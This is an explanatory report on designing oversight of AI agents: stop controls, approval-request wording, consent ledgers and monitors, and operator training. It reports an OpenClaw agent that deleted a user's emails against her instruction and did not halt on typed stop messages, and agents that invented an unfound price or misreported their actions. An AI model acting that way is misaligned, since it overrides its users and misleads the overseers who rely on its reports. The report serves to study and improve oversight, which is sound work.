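cos θ metres up the screen and sin θ metres sideways.

If the joystick's directions are rotated 30 degrees from the screen's, an upward push that moves the vehicle one metre takes it 87 centimetres up the screen and 50 sideways. At 90 degrees, the same push moves it only sideways, and at 180 degrees, it moves down. Software can correct this by rotating the joystick's commands by the same angle in the opposite direction.

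The correction has to change whenever the operator switches to a camera with a different twist. Worringham and Beringer cite a 1994 study by Cunningham and Welch, which found that people can learn more than one mapping but still confuse them after a switch. In 33-second tracking trials, the confusion lasted up to ten seconds. That would be too long for an operator who switches cameras to avoid an imminent collision, because the first movement after the switch is the one that matters.

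A delayed picture makes a wrong start travel further. If the machine moves at speed *v*, the signal takes *d* seconds to go there and back, and the operator needs *r* seconds to react to what they see, the machine covers

*v* × (*d* + *r*)

before a reversed command reaches it. At 0.4 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second, that is 20 centimetres without a delay and 60 centimetres with a delay of one second. Lowering the machine's speed shortens the distance in proportion. But a compatible mapping prevents most of the wrong starts, so it is the better investment when the delay is unavoidable.

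### Four mappings and a 600-millisecond deadline

Vu and colleagues tested how a short deadline affects people's use of mappings they have already learned. Their 48 students watched a row of four boxes on a screen and pressed one of four keys when a white circle appeared in a box. Each student learned one of four mappings from boxes to keys. The compatible mapping gave each box the key in the same position. The mirrored mapping reversed the order, so the leftmost box had the rightmost key. The mixed mapping used compatible keys for the two boxes on the left and mirrored keys for the two on the right. The random mapping followed no rule.

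The students first practised for 1,600 trials with two seconds to answer each. Practice reduced errors by 12.6 percentage points for the random mapping but only 0.3 points for the compatible one, where they made few errors to begin with. They then did 300 more trials at two seconds, 600 with a deadline of 600 milliseconds, and another 300 at two seconds. After each part, they rated their workload from 0 to 100. The average rose from 44 to 68 under the short deadline and fell back to 45 afterwards, so the deadline, not fatigue, probably caused the increase.

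Under the deadline, students with the mirrored, mixed and random mappings answered about as fast as those with the compatible one, but their error rates rose more, and rose most with the random mapping. In an older experiment by Castaneda and Lipsitt, which Vu and colleagues describe, people with a one-second limit made fewer errors than people without one when each switch was directly below its light, but more errors when the correct switch was next to the one below the light.

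Vu and colleagues conclude that students with incompatible mappings "reverted" to the natural key under stress. Their figures support this much better for one mapping than for the other two. They report errors as percentages of each group's total across both deadlines. For the mirrored mapping, pressing the natural key by mistake made up 18% of all errors at two seconds and 29% at 600 milliseconds, which looks like a large shift. But other errors rose too, from 23% to 30%. To see whether the *kind* of error changed, the natural key's share has to be worked out separately for each deadline:

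| Mapping | Natural key's share of errors at two seconds | At 600 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 44% | 49% |
| Random | 61% | 63% |
| Mixed | 48% | 81% |

A student who pressed a wrong key at random would hit the natural one at most a third of the time, so habit affected all three groups even without much pressure. Under the deadline, students using the mirrored and random mappings made more errors of every kind. Only the mixed group's errors shifted strongly toward the natural key, with other errors falling from 25% to 10% of its total. The small changes in the first two rows could be due to chance, since each mapping had about a dozen students and there was no statistical test of these shares.

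One possible reason is that the natural key was correct for half the boxes in the mixed mapping. Students practised using it throughout the experiment, and in a hurry they may have used it for the other half too. If so, an exception to a familiar rule is especially risky. Suppose the Enter key closes most of the hospital agent's messages but approves the deletion when the message is an approval request. An operator who has pressed Enter hundreds of times to close messages could then approve the deletion out of habit.

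### The levers of a roof bolter

In underground coal mines, operators use a bank of levers to position a machine that drills bolts into the roof. Moving a lever the wrong way can crush someone. *Directional Control-Response Compatibility Relationships Assessed by Physical Simulation*, by Steiner, Burgess-Limerick and Porter, reports an experiment with a working mock-up of such a machine.

The 48 participants, aged 21 to 61, each did 240 trials. In each trial, they watched a short video of the machine's arm doing something, then chose one of five levers and moved it to produce the same result. The levers were horizontal in half the conditions and vertical in the rest, and each type had two opposite mappings. One lever only changed the colour of a light. Since a colour has no direction to match, that lever's median error rate of 2.1% gives a rough baseline for forgetting and slips.

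People made very few errors when they raised the arm by lifting a horizontal lever. They made more when they raised it by pushing a vertical lever away from them, and even more when either mapping was reversed.

Swinging the arm sideways was harder, with a median error rate above 5% in every arrangement, although some arrangements were better than others. Steiner and colleagues attribute this to the angle between the two movements, because the levers moved up and down or back and forth while the arm swung across. Reversing the mapping wouldn't change that angle, so the designer would have to turn or move the lever to make it travel in the same direction as the arm. This is worth doing because the operator stands between the swinging arm and the mine wall.

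When people disagree about what an action is, no control direction will suit all of them. Lowering a stabilising jack, for example, pushes against the ground and steadies or lifts the machine, so one person may think of the lever as lowering something and another as raising something. Neither mapping for this lever was significantly better.

Designers can't always find the natural mapping by asking people, either. In a 1988 study by Simpson and Chan, people said they expected the arm to rise when they pushed a horizontal lever down, as the far end of a see-saw does. But in earlier experiments with a virtual machine, and in the mock-up experiment, people made the fewest errors when the lever and the arm moved the same way. The statements and the errors came from different groups of people, which may explain part of the disagreement, but Steiner and colleagues cite two other studies that found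 similar gaps between what people say and do. An assessor at the hospital who has asked operators what "refuse" does should also watch them use it.

The trials lasted about ten seconds each and had no tight deadline, so the error rates don't show how often people would make mistakes with half a second to pull back from a falling roof. But the results from Vu and colleagues suggest that time pressure would worsen performance more with the poor arrangements than with the good ones.

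### From levers to buttons

An "approve" button has no direction to match, so what people expect from it depends on what the word means to them and what buttons with that label did in other programs they have used. The students in Vu and colleagues' study pressed keys, but they were still matching one position to another. Few studies have directly tested whether the same principles apply to words such as "pause" or "always allow".

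Even results about position and direction may not carry over from one kind of control to another. *Stimulus-response compatibility with pure and mixed mappings in a flight task environment* (Yamaguchi and Proctor, 2006) describes a simulated flight task in which participants sometimes had to deal with compatible and incompatible mappings together. When the two were combined, the compatible mapping kept its advantage if participants turned a yoke, an aircraft's steering control, but lost it if they pressed buttons.

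The older research applies most directly to button placement. If the hospital buys agents from two suppliers, and one puts "refuse" on the left and the other on the right, a hurried operator may press the wrong button. The hospital can avoid this by showing both agents' requests in the same window with the buttons in fixed places. This costs little, so it is reasonable to do it without waiting for an experiment on approval requests.

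Wording can cause the same kind of problem as the stabilising jack. If a message asks "Cancel the deletion?" and offers "OK" and "Cancel", an operator could take "Cancel" to mean either stopping the deletion or dismissing the question. Buttons labelled "Delete the volume" and "Keep the volume" avoid this ambiguity.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. It ran on a Mac mini at her home, and she messaged it from her phone. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to compress the earlier conversation to make room (called compaction), and the instruction was lost.

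The agent began deleting messages in bulk. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent as later saying it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails", though an agent's own count isn't reliable evidence.

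Yue apparently could have stopped it from her phone. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling her that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, and points out that she never sent that word alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* also reports that commenters told her "stop" was built into the program. So "stop" was a control, while "Stop don't do anything" was a message for the language model to interpret, even though both went into the same text box on the phone.

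Yue's posts don't show whether she forgot the single word under pressure or had never heard of it. The case therefore isn't evidence that people revert to natural responses, but it does show what someone in a hurry naturally typed, which the designers had not allowed for. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for a version that came out just after the incident list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new phrases that abort a task. The program also began to accept punctuation after them, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!"

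In three minutes, Yue, an expert in AI safety, typed three plain commands telling the agent to stop, and none of them worked. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but if a design depends on the operator remembering that one word works and a longer sentence doesn't, the operator will probably need that knowledge when they have the least time to recall it.

### What "pause" and "stop" cover

OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists about 20 English phrases that abort a task, including the three Yue used. A phrase works only if it is the whole message, and "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so it doesn't abort a task. By default, the program passes other messages to the agent as guidance at the next "model boundary", roughly the next time the agent consults the language model. A command that is already running can finish before then.

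A longer list catches more of what people type, but a program could also treat any message that *might* mean "stop" as an order to stop. Suppose that a needless stop costs *F* minutes, that ignoring a real one costs *M*, and that the message means "stop" with probability *p*. Stopping is the better choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a needless stop wastes 2 minutes and a missed one leads to three hours of restoring email, the threshold for stopping is 2/182, or about 1%, so almost any worried message should halt the agent. If the agent is moving a database and an interruption would take an hour to repair, the threshold rises to 60/240, or 25%. The program could then finish or reverse the current step before stopping, as long as it tells the operator it is doing so.

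"Stop" may also leave some work running. To end background processes in OpenClaw, the user has to ask the agent to run a separate command. In the agent Hermes, "/stop" kills all running background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. Someone who moves from Hermes to OpenClaw could reasonably expect "stop" to do the same. At the hospital, the agent might have sent a batch of deletions to the storage system before the operator pressed "stop". The agent would then stop immediately, but the storage system would go on deleting.

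A familiar key can do several things in one program. In GitHub's Copilot agent for the command line, Escape cancels the current operation only if no permission request is open and no instructions are waiting. GitHub explains that if a request is open, Escape refuses it and the agent continues without the tool it asked for. If instructions are waiting, Escape clears them while the current work continues. Ctrl+C stops everything at once. In another version of GitHub's page, Escape removes only the latest waiting instruction, so someone who learned the key from one version could misjudge how much one press clears.

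This arrangement makes sense because operators often want to refuse one action without abandoning the task. But it is dangerous for Escape's effect to depend on what is open on the screen, since a worried operator may be looking at the files instead. An emergency control should do the same thing in every state. If the agent also offers a gentler control, its label should show what will continue, for example "Refuse this, keep working".

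"Pause" is similarly ambiguous. It could freeze the agent at once, let it finish the current command, or let it finish a whole batch. In the hospital's outage mode, the operator also needs to know whether pausing stops the 30-second countdown. If it doesn't, an operator who presses "pause" to get time to think will lose the volume when the countdown ends.

For both controls, the screen should report the effect. A message like "Agent stopped, 3 deletions still running" shows operators that they have more to do, while "Stop requested" confirms only that they pressed the button.

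### What "approve" and "always allow" cover

The words "approve" and "always allow" don't show how much they permit or for how long. The buttons themselves could state this:

| Vague label | What the operator may expect | A label that gives the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | This volume only | "Delete volume 12 once" |
| Always allow | Until the outage is over | "Delete any unused volume without asking, until switched off" |
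| Never allow | The agent can't delete anything | "Block the delete command" |

The second label is long, but someone who reads it before pressing is less likely to be surprised later. The label is accurate only if the software enforces the scope it describes, so the hospital has to check that the software limits "once" to a single time.

Standing rules let operators make broader choices, but people may not use them to decide much in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person.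 The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with rules blocked 40% of the seven excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

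The result doesn't show that standing rules are worse in general. Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, so assignment to that group wasn't fully random. Some of the excessive actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which over 80% of people in every group approved when asked. People with rules may have approved more often because they felt the rules already protected them, but the experiment didn't test that. At the least, "ask" should not count as a protection until someone has measured how well the operator answers.

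A "never" rule can fail in a different way, because the software may not recognise an action the rule covers. Yan also built a program that used a language model to label agents' tools by their likely consequences. In a simulation on a deliberately difficult set of tools, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. An operator who sets "never delete" may believe the agent can no longer delete anything, but it could still do so with a tool whose description doesn't make clear that it deletes. Removing the agent's access rights to the pharmacy's volumes would be safer than relying on the label.

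### Choosing a mapping

A compatible mapping should be the first choice. On a machine, the lever should move in the direction the operator sees the arm move. In software, the closest equivalent is a control that does what people already try to do with it. Designers can find out what that is by asking untrained people to stop a running agent and recording what they type or press first. If half of them write a sentence, the program should accept sentences as stop commands.

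If no compatible mapping is possible, Vu and colleagues recommend a systematic rule. They found that people performed similarly with the mirrored and mixed mappings, and suggest that having a system may matter more than the number of rules. But the mixed group shifted to the natural key under the deadline, which is a reason to prefer one rule without exceptions. In software, such a rule might be that closing a message never approves anything, whichever agent sent it.

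Any mapping that departs from what people expect also needs a test at working speed, with the deadline, distractions and equipment of the real job. Vu and colleagues advise comparing arrangements under time pressure. A test without a deadline could miss the problem, because practised students with incompatible mappings did much better when they had two seconds to respond. The assessor should count the first movement or press even if the person then corrects it, because that first action may do the damage.

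A small test is enough to find a large mismatch between what a control does and what people expect. If people move a control the wrong way 20% of the time, as they did with the joystick when it broke the visual-field rule, the chance that 20 people all get their first attempt right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Detecting rarer errors takes far more trials. To test "stop", the assessor should have operators use it from both the phone and the main computer while the agent is busy with a long batch, and measure the time from the operator's first attempt to the last change the agent's commands make.

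## Design approval requests that show the effect of the action

A button labelled "Delete volume 12 once" shows the operator what they are permitting, but not that the night's medication orders are on volume 12. The approval request itself has to include that information.

An exact description of the agent's next step doesn't always show the operator what that step will do. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user allowed only summary totals to go to the auditor. A request to send report.csv could correctly list the command, the file and the recipient without showing that the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

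Most of the evidence on what requests should contain comes from experiments with software agents, so it applies to the hospital more directly than results on levers or cockpits. The participants were volunteers, members of an online panel or employees of a technology company, and a wrong decision had no consequences for them. An experiment with airline pilots and an incident with a robotaxi provide further evidence.

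### Tracking where a file came from

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to bring the history of an action into the request. One program records every command the agent issues, with its details and results, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. Another program keeps a list of each file's origins. Whenever the agent writes a file, the new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it:

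origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ origins(input 2) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ combines the lists, and ⊇ means the new file's list contains at least everything in them. So report.csv keeps "raw invoice rows" among its origins, and so would a copy under another name. The list may include inputs that didn't affect the file's contents, because the designers preferred listing too many inputs to omitting a sensitive one without warning.

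In the invoice case, the monitor, the part of the system that checks the restriction, checks both where the file's data came from and how the agent derived the file. Origin alone isn't enough to decide the case, because even a file that contains only totals comes from the raw rows the agent added up. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

The ledger then combines the file's history and the pending command into one statement of what the command would do. In the invoice case, the operator reads that the attachment contains material from the raw rows and would go to the approved auditor. The statement appears directly above the buttons, and the user's restriction appears at the top in the user's own words. The operator can open the logged events behind the statement. The display leaves out the monitor's verdict, so the operator has to judge whether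 the effect breaks the restriction. Approval covers only the exact command on the screen, so an agent that changed the recipient afterwards would need to ask again.

A request designed on the same principles could look like this at the hospital:

| | The agent's original request | A request that shows the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Not shown | "Don't delete data that a clinical system uses" |
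| Action | Delete volume 12, 400 GB | Delete volume 12, 400 GB, with the backups on it |
| Effect | "Unused volume" | The pharmacy system saved tonight's medication orders here at 21:40. It would lose them |
| Missing evidence | Not shown | No information on whether another copy exists |
| If nobody answers | A countdown | The agent deletes the volume in 30 seconds |

The hospital could not produce the second version from a record of the agent's commands alone, because the pharmacy system wrote the orders to the volume. The storage system would also have to record which programs write to each volume.

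### What more information achieved

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 approval requests from simulated tasks involving email, documents and purchases. Half of the requested actions would have broken the user's restriction. Each volunteer used one of four displays. The first, the plain request, gave a short description. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third also added the restriction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's effect.

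| Display | Unsafe approvals | Harmless requests allowed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, which reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points between the first display and the third. Organising the same information reduced them by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% credible interval for the adjusted figure runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have been no better than the log. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. The study gives good reason to include the restriction and the relevant history in a request, but less reason to prefer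 one arrangement of them.

Volunteers found the request with the ledger more demanding, rating their workload at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the plain request. They also refused harmless actions slightly more often with the ledger. More than half of their decisions with it took longer than the hospital's 30-second countdown, so the hospital will have to lengthen the countdown if it adopts this kind of request.

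The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers allowed seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses these chains too much. For example, an agent at the hospital might delete an index that a second program uses to find the medication orders on another volume. The ledger entry "The index would be gone" would be true, but the operator needs to know that the pharmacy could no longer find the orders. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing such chains in a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

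### When the statement of effect is wrong or missing

The study assumed that the statements of effect were correct. To find out how often a monitor would supply correct statements, Hossain and colleagues separately tested their monitor on 120 scripted steps that broke a restriction. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless steps. It found 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had the links between files and their origins, 48 without those links, and 51 when parts of the log were missing.

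A monitor can also block an action without requesting approval. Two agents built on small language models carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 runs without blocking and in 13 with it. Blocking also reduced the number of harmless tasks they completed from 214 to 206 out of 240. When the log was incomplete, the monitor stopped many more harmless actions because it couldn't establish their history.

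Hossain and colleagues therefore propose that the software block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, with a note listing the missing evidence. This makes sense for the hospital, because an operator can phone the pharmacy about a volume whose use nobody recorded. But the operator would see mostly difficult cases, and the 24.2% rate of unsafe approvals may not hold for those.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

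A display can help people find errors faster but also make them more confident when they miss one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent in these studies, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and followed its work in a detailed log. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed the estimate. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when it had added only two.

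The second study compared three summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because a series of steps can look sensible even if the agent carried one out badly. The study tested the three summaries on different tasks, though, which may explain some of the difference.

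For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 without it. All these results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

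Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. A tick appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The results may differ because the ledger relied on an independent record and gave no verdict. But the ledger's statements were also always correct, so the volunteers had no false statement to believe. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

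Until someone runs that experiment, the hospital should avoid ticks and labels such as "safe to delete". The request should instead show a fact the operator can weigh, such as "No program has written to this volume since 3 March", and cite the storage log so that the operator can check it. It should also show the agent's assumptions. For example, an agent might treat a volume as unused because nobody opened it today, an assumption the operator might reject at once.

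### A question about a school bus

The wording of a question can hide from an operator that the answer will make a machine move. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo robotaxi that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone.

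The assistant had only described a scene, but the answer worked like an approval because the car had been waiting for it before moving on. A request that showed the effect might have been "Drive past this bus?", with the picture and a note that the car had stopped because the bus might be loading children. That would make the stakes clearer but wouldn't help an assistant who couldn't see the lights, so the request should also include a "can't tell" answer that keeps the car where it is.

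The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't include how long the assistant took, what the screen showed or why the assistant answered "No". The board has not determined the probable cause. The assistant could have misread the picture or pressed the wrong button, and these errors need different remedies. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, so their drivers made the same error or ignored the law. The US road safety regulator has since opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

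### Misread, or welcome after all?

People also approve actions they never asked for, even when the request describes those actions plainly. In the simulated day that Yan designed, participants who decided on every action allowed 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Participants who had first written their own rules allowed two-thirds of such actions they were asked about.

Approval rates varied greatly from one action to another:

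| Action beyond the task | Decided on every action | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
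| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The second column covers only the actions that participants' rules referred back to them.

The airport call looks more like a welcome extra than an action whose effect participants misjudged. The request was "Call the airport to confirm your flight", so a participant who allowed it presumably expected a phone call. If the participant was happy with that, there was no misjudgement, even though the task didn't require the call. Approving the call wasn't unsafe either, because nobody had forbidden it. Yan's 40.3% and the 55.0% for the plain request in the invoice study therefore measure different things.

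Leaving out the airport call lowers the rate to 32% for those who decided on every action and 61% for those who wrote rules, so the call doesn't explain the gap between the groups. The other approvals are harder to interpret. Reading bank transactions may help with a travel budget, but a participant might not have considered what else the agent would learn from them. The request named the data but didn't say what would happen to it afterwards.

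Participants' earlier answers suggest that some approvals did not simply reflect a settled preference. Before the simulated day, Yan asked people in every group which kinds of action they would want an agent to take. In the group with rules, 56 requests were for a kind of action that the participant had said the agent should never take, and participants allowed 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw a specific case, or forgotten their earlier answer.

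Asking operators afterwards whether they were fine with an action could separate welcome extras from mistakes. At the end, Yan showed participants the actions that had gone ahead and let them choose between "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" and "Not sure", but the paper doesn't report their choices. A person can also be fine with an action whose effect they still misunderstand, so the hospital should ask this question in addition to the ones about what operators expect.

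### Consent under a deadline

None of these experiments with software agents set a strict deadline. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could continue after a timer turned red at five minutes, and they were checking finished work rather than approving an action. Olson and Sarter (2001) ran a closer test in aviation, reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed actions, and the pilots had to consent before it carried them out.

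In every descent, either the instruction combined incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the proposed action. They did particularly badly when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction.

The hospital operator could make the same mistake. "Free 400 gigabytes so that the records system can restart" is a sensible goal, and an operator with half a minute may check the goal but not the method. The request should therefore start with how the agent will reach the goal and what else that will change. Evidence and history can follow. This order is an inference from the pilots' errors. The pilots also had to fly the aircraft while they decided, so the experiment applies better to an operator in the middle of an outage than to one who can give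 a request full attention.

### When to ask

An agent that asks for confirmation only at the end of a long task can waste a lot of work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in which confirming intermediate steps shortened tasks by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. In a preliminary study, people were dissatisfied with confirming only at the end.

A simple calculation shows where the saving can come from. Suppose that a task has ten steps of one minute each, that every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and that everything after an error has to be done again. If *q* is the chance that a step goes right, the expected number of minutes wasted before a check after *n* steps is

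*n* − (*q* + *q*² + … + *qⁿ*)

With *q* = 0.95 and one check after ten steps, the agent wastes 2.4 minutes on average. With checks after the fifth and tenth steps, it wastes 1.4 minutes, 0.7 in each half. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes the operator less than about a minute. This calculation assumes that the operator finds every error, which the aquarium task gives good reason to doubt.

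The calculation covers only wasted work. If the sixth step irreversibly deletes something or sends data outside the organisation, the operator has to check before it, even if that is an inconvenient place to stop. A check after the agent makes an important assumption can also prevent later steps from building on it, as it could have with the invented youth price.

Asking for approval more often also has risks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while remembering the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions. They also warn of approval fatigue, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test how many requests are too many.

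Asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful. A third group in Yan's experiment answered ten requests instead of 18, because a language model had let the other eight actions through. The ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task. Participants allowed those seven 46% of the time, slightly more often than the group that answered all 18 requests (40%). One session of about 11 minutes is too short to test fatigue, so fewer requests may still help over a full shift. But the hospital can't assume that its operators will spend the saved time reading the remaining requests more closely.

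### Grouping requests by effect

Grouping requests reduces interruptions, and some participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted the agent to ask its questions together. A group can make a harmful action easier or harder to see, depending on what it contains.

At the hospital, one request could cover ten volumes that the agent describes as unused. If each deletion has an independent 1% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. An operator who checks the first three and presses "allow all" may delete the medication orders with the rest. The request would be safer if it grouped the nine volumes that no program has used for months and showed the tenth separately. The operator should also be able to exclude one volume from the group without refusing the others.

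The invoice example is a reason to group steps that lead to the same effect. If an agent asked separately to read the invoices, create a file and send it, each request could look harmless. An operator who reviewed the requests together would see that the agent was going to send raw rows to the auditor. Sorting requests by command ("three file operations") or by arrival time would not reliably group those steps.

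An operator who has allowed similar actions many times may want a standing rule instead of another group. Yan suggests that the software could propose a narrow rule for the person to confirm, such as one that lets an agent send messages to a particular recipient but requires it to ask about new ones. A rule that covers only recipients would also fall short in the invoice example, where the auditor was an approved recipient, so the rule would have to cover what the agent may send as well.

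Some requests need an answer other than "allow" or "refuse". Four of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. An operator who can choose "move this volume to another disk" doesn't have to decide between a longer outage and a risky deletion.

### Preview and undo

Before an action runs, a preview shows its result, such as a list of the files that a command would remove. The software can calculate the result from data about the system, or run the command on a copy and compare the copy before and after. Using a copy is particularly useful for a setup script, because operators can't tell much from the script's name about what it will change.

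A preview can show effects only on the systems included in the copy. If the hospital copies the storage system but not the pharmacy system, the preview will show 400 gigabytes of free space and no failure. A preview also goes out of date. If the operator looks at it at 21:30 and the pharmacy starts using the volume at 21:35, an approval at 21:40 is based on outdated information. The storage system should check again just before the deletion and send a new approval request if anything relevant has changed.

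An undo also covers effects that nobody thought to simulate, but the harm may begin before anyone notices it. In an invented example, ten of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. If an operator spends 33 seconds reviewing each request and approves a quarter of the harmful ones, the reviews take about nine hours and two or three harmful actions go ahead. If the agent acts without asking, and the operator notices and reverses three-quarters of the harmful actions in time, two or three again cause lasting damage. The operator saves the nine hours, but the other seven or eight harmful actions cause disruption until the operator reverses them.

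The undo is the better choice if those disruptions are minor, as with a draft filed in the wrong folder. But even a short disruption may be unacceptable if nurses need the missing data. The undo also helps only if the operator notices the harm, so after each action the software should report what changed and how long the operator can still reverse it.

For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. Yan did not test this design. The hospital's agent uses the same kind of countdown before permanently deleting a volume, so an operator who is away from the screen can neither cancel the deletion nor undo it.

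Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to return to the step where something went wrong, correct it and let the agent continue from there. Later steps may depend on the faulty one, so this requires more than a button that reverses the latest action. If the records system has already filled the disk space that a deletion freed, the hospital has to find other space before it can restore the volume. Before the operator presses the undo button, it should show that other space is needed and which work done since the deletion would be lost.

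## Train operators for surprises and short deadlines

Clear requests and an undo button help only if the operator recognises that something is wrong and knows what to do. Training can teach operators how the agent works and how it fails, build a habit of checking, and help them use the controls faster. It can't make up for a request that leaves out the fact the decision depends on, or for a countdown that is far too short. In the earlier invented hospital example, the operator had 30 seconds but needed 73, and would still need more than 63 if training halved the time they spent reading, deciding and pressing a button.

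The evidence comes from experiments with students supervising a simulated life-support system, airline pilots in flight simulators, and people pressing keys in a laboratory. None used an agent built on a language model. The life-support task is the closest to the hospital's, because a computer proposes a repair and the operator decides whether to accept it.

### Hearing about failures and meeting them

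A warning that the agent can make mistakes is the easiest thing to add to a course, but similar warnings were not enough for many drivers in the Volvo experiments.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared only warning people that an automated aid could fail with also letting them experience its failures. In the study, 23 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, a computer aid was supposed to raise an alarm, name the fault and suggest a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told the students how many faults they had detected.

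All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The students who had experienced missed faults also looked up information roughly a third more often when no alarm was on.

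When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did almost equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the second had learned in training. At the hospital, an operator who learned this on the job could lose a night's medication orders.

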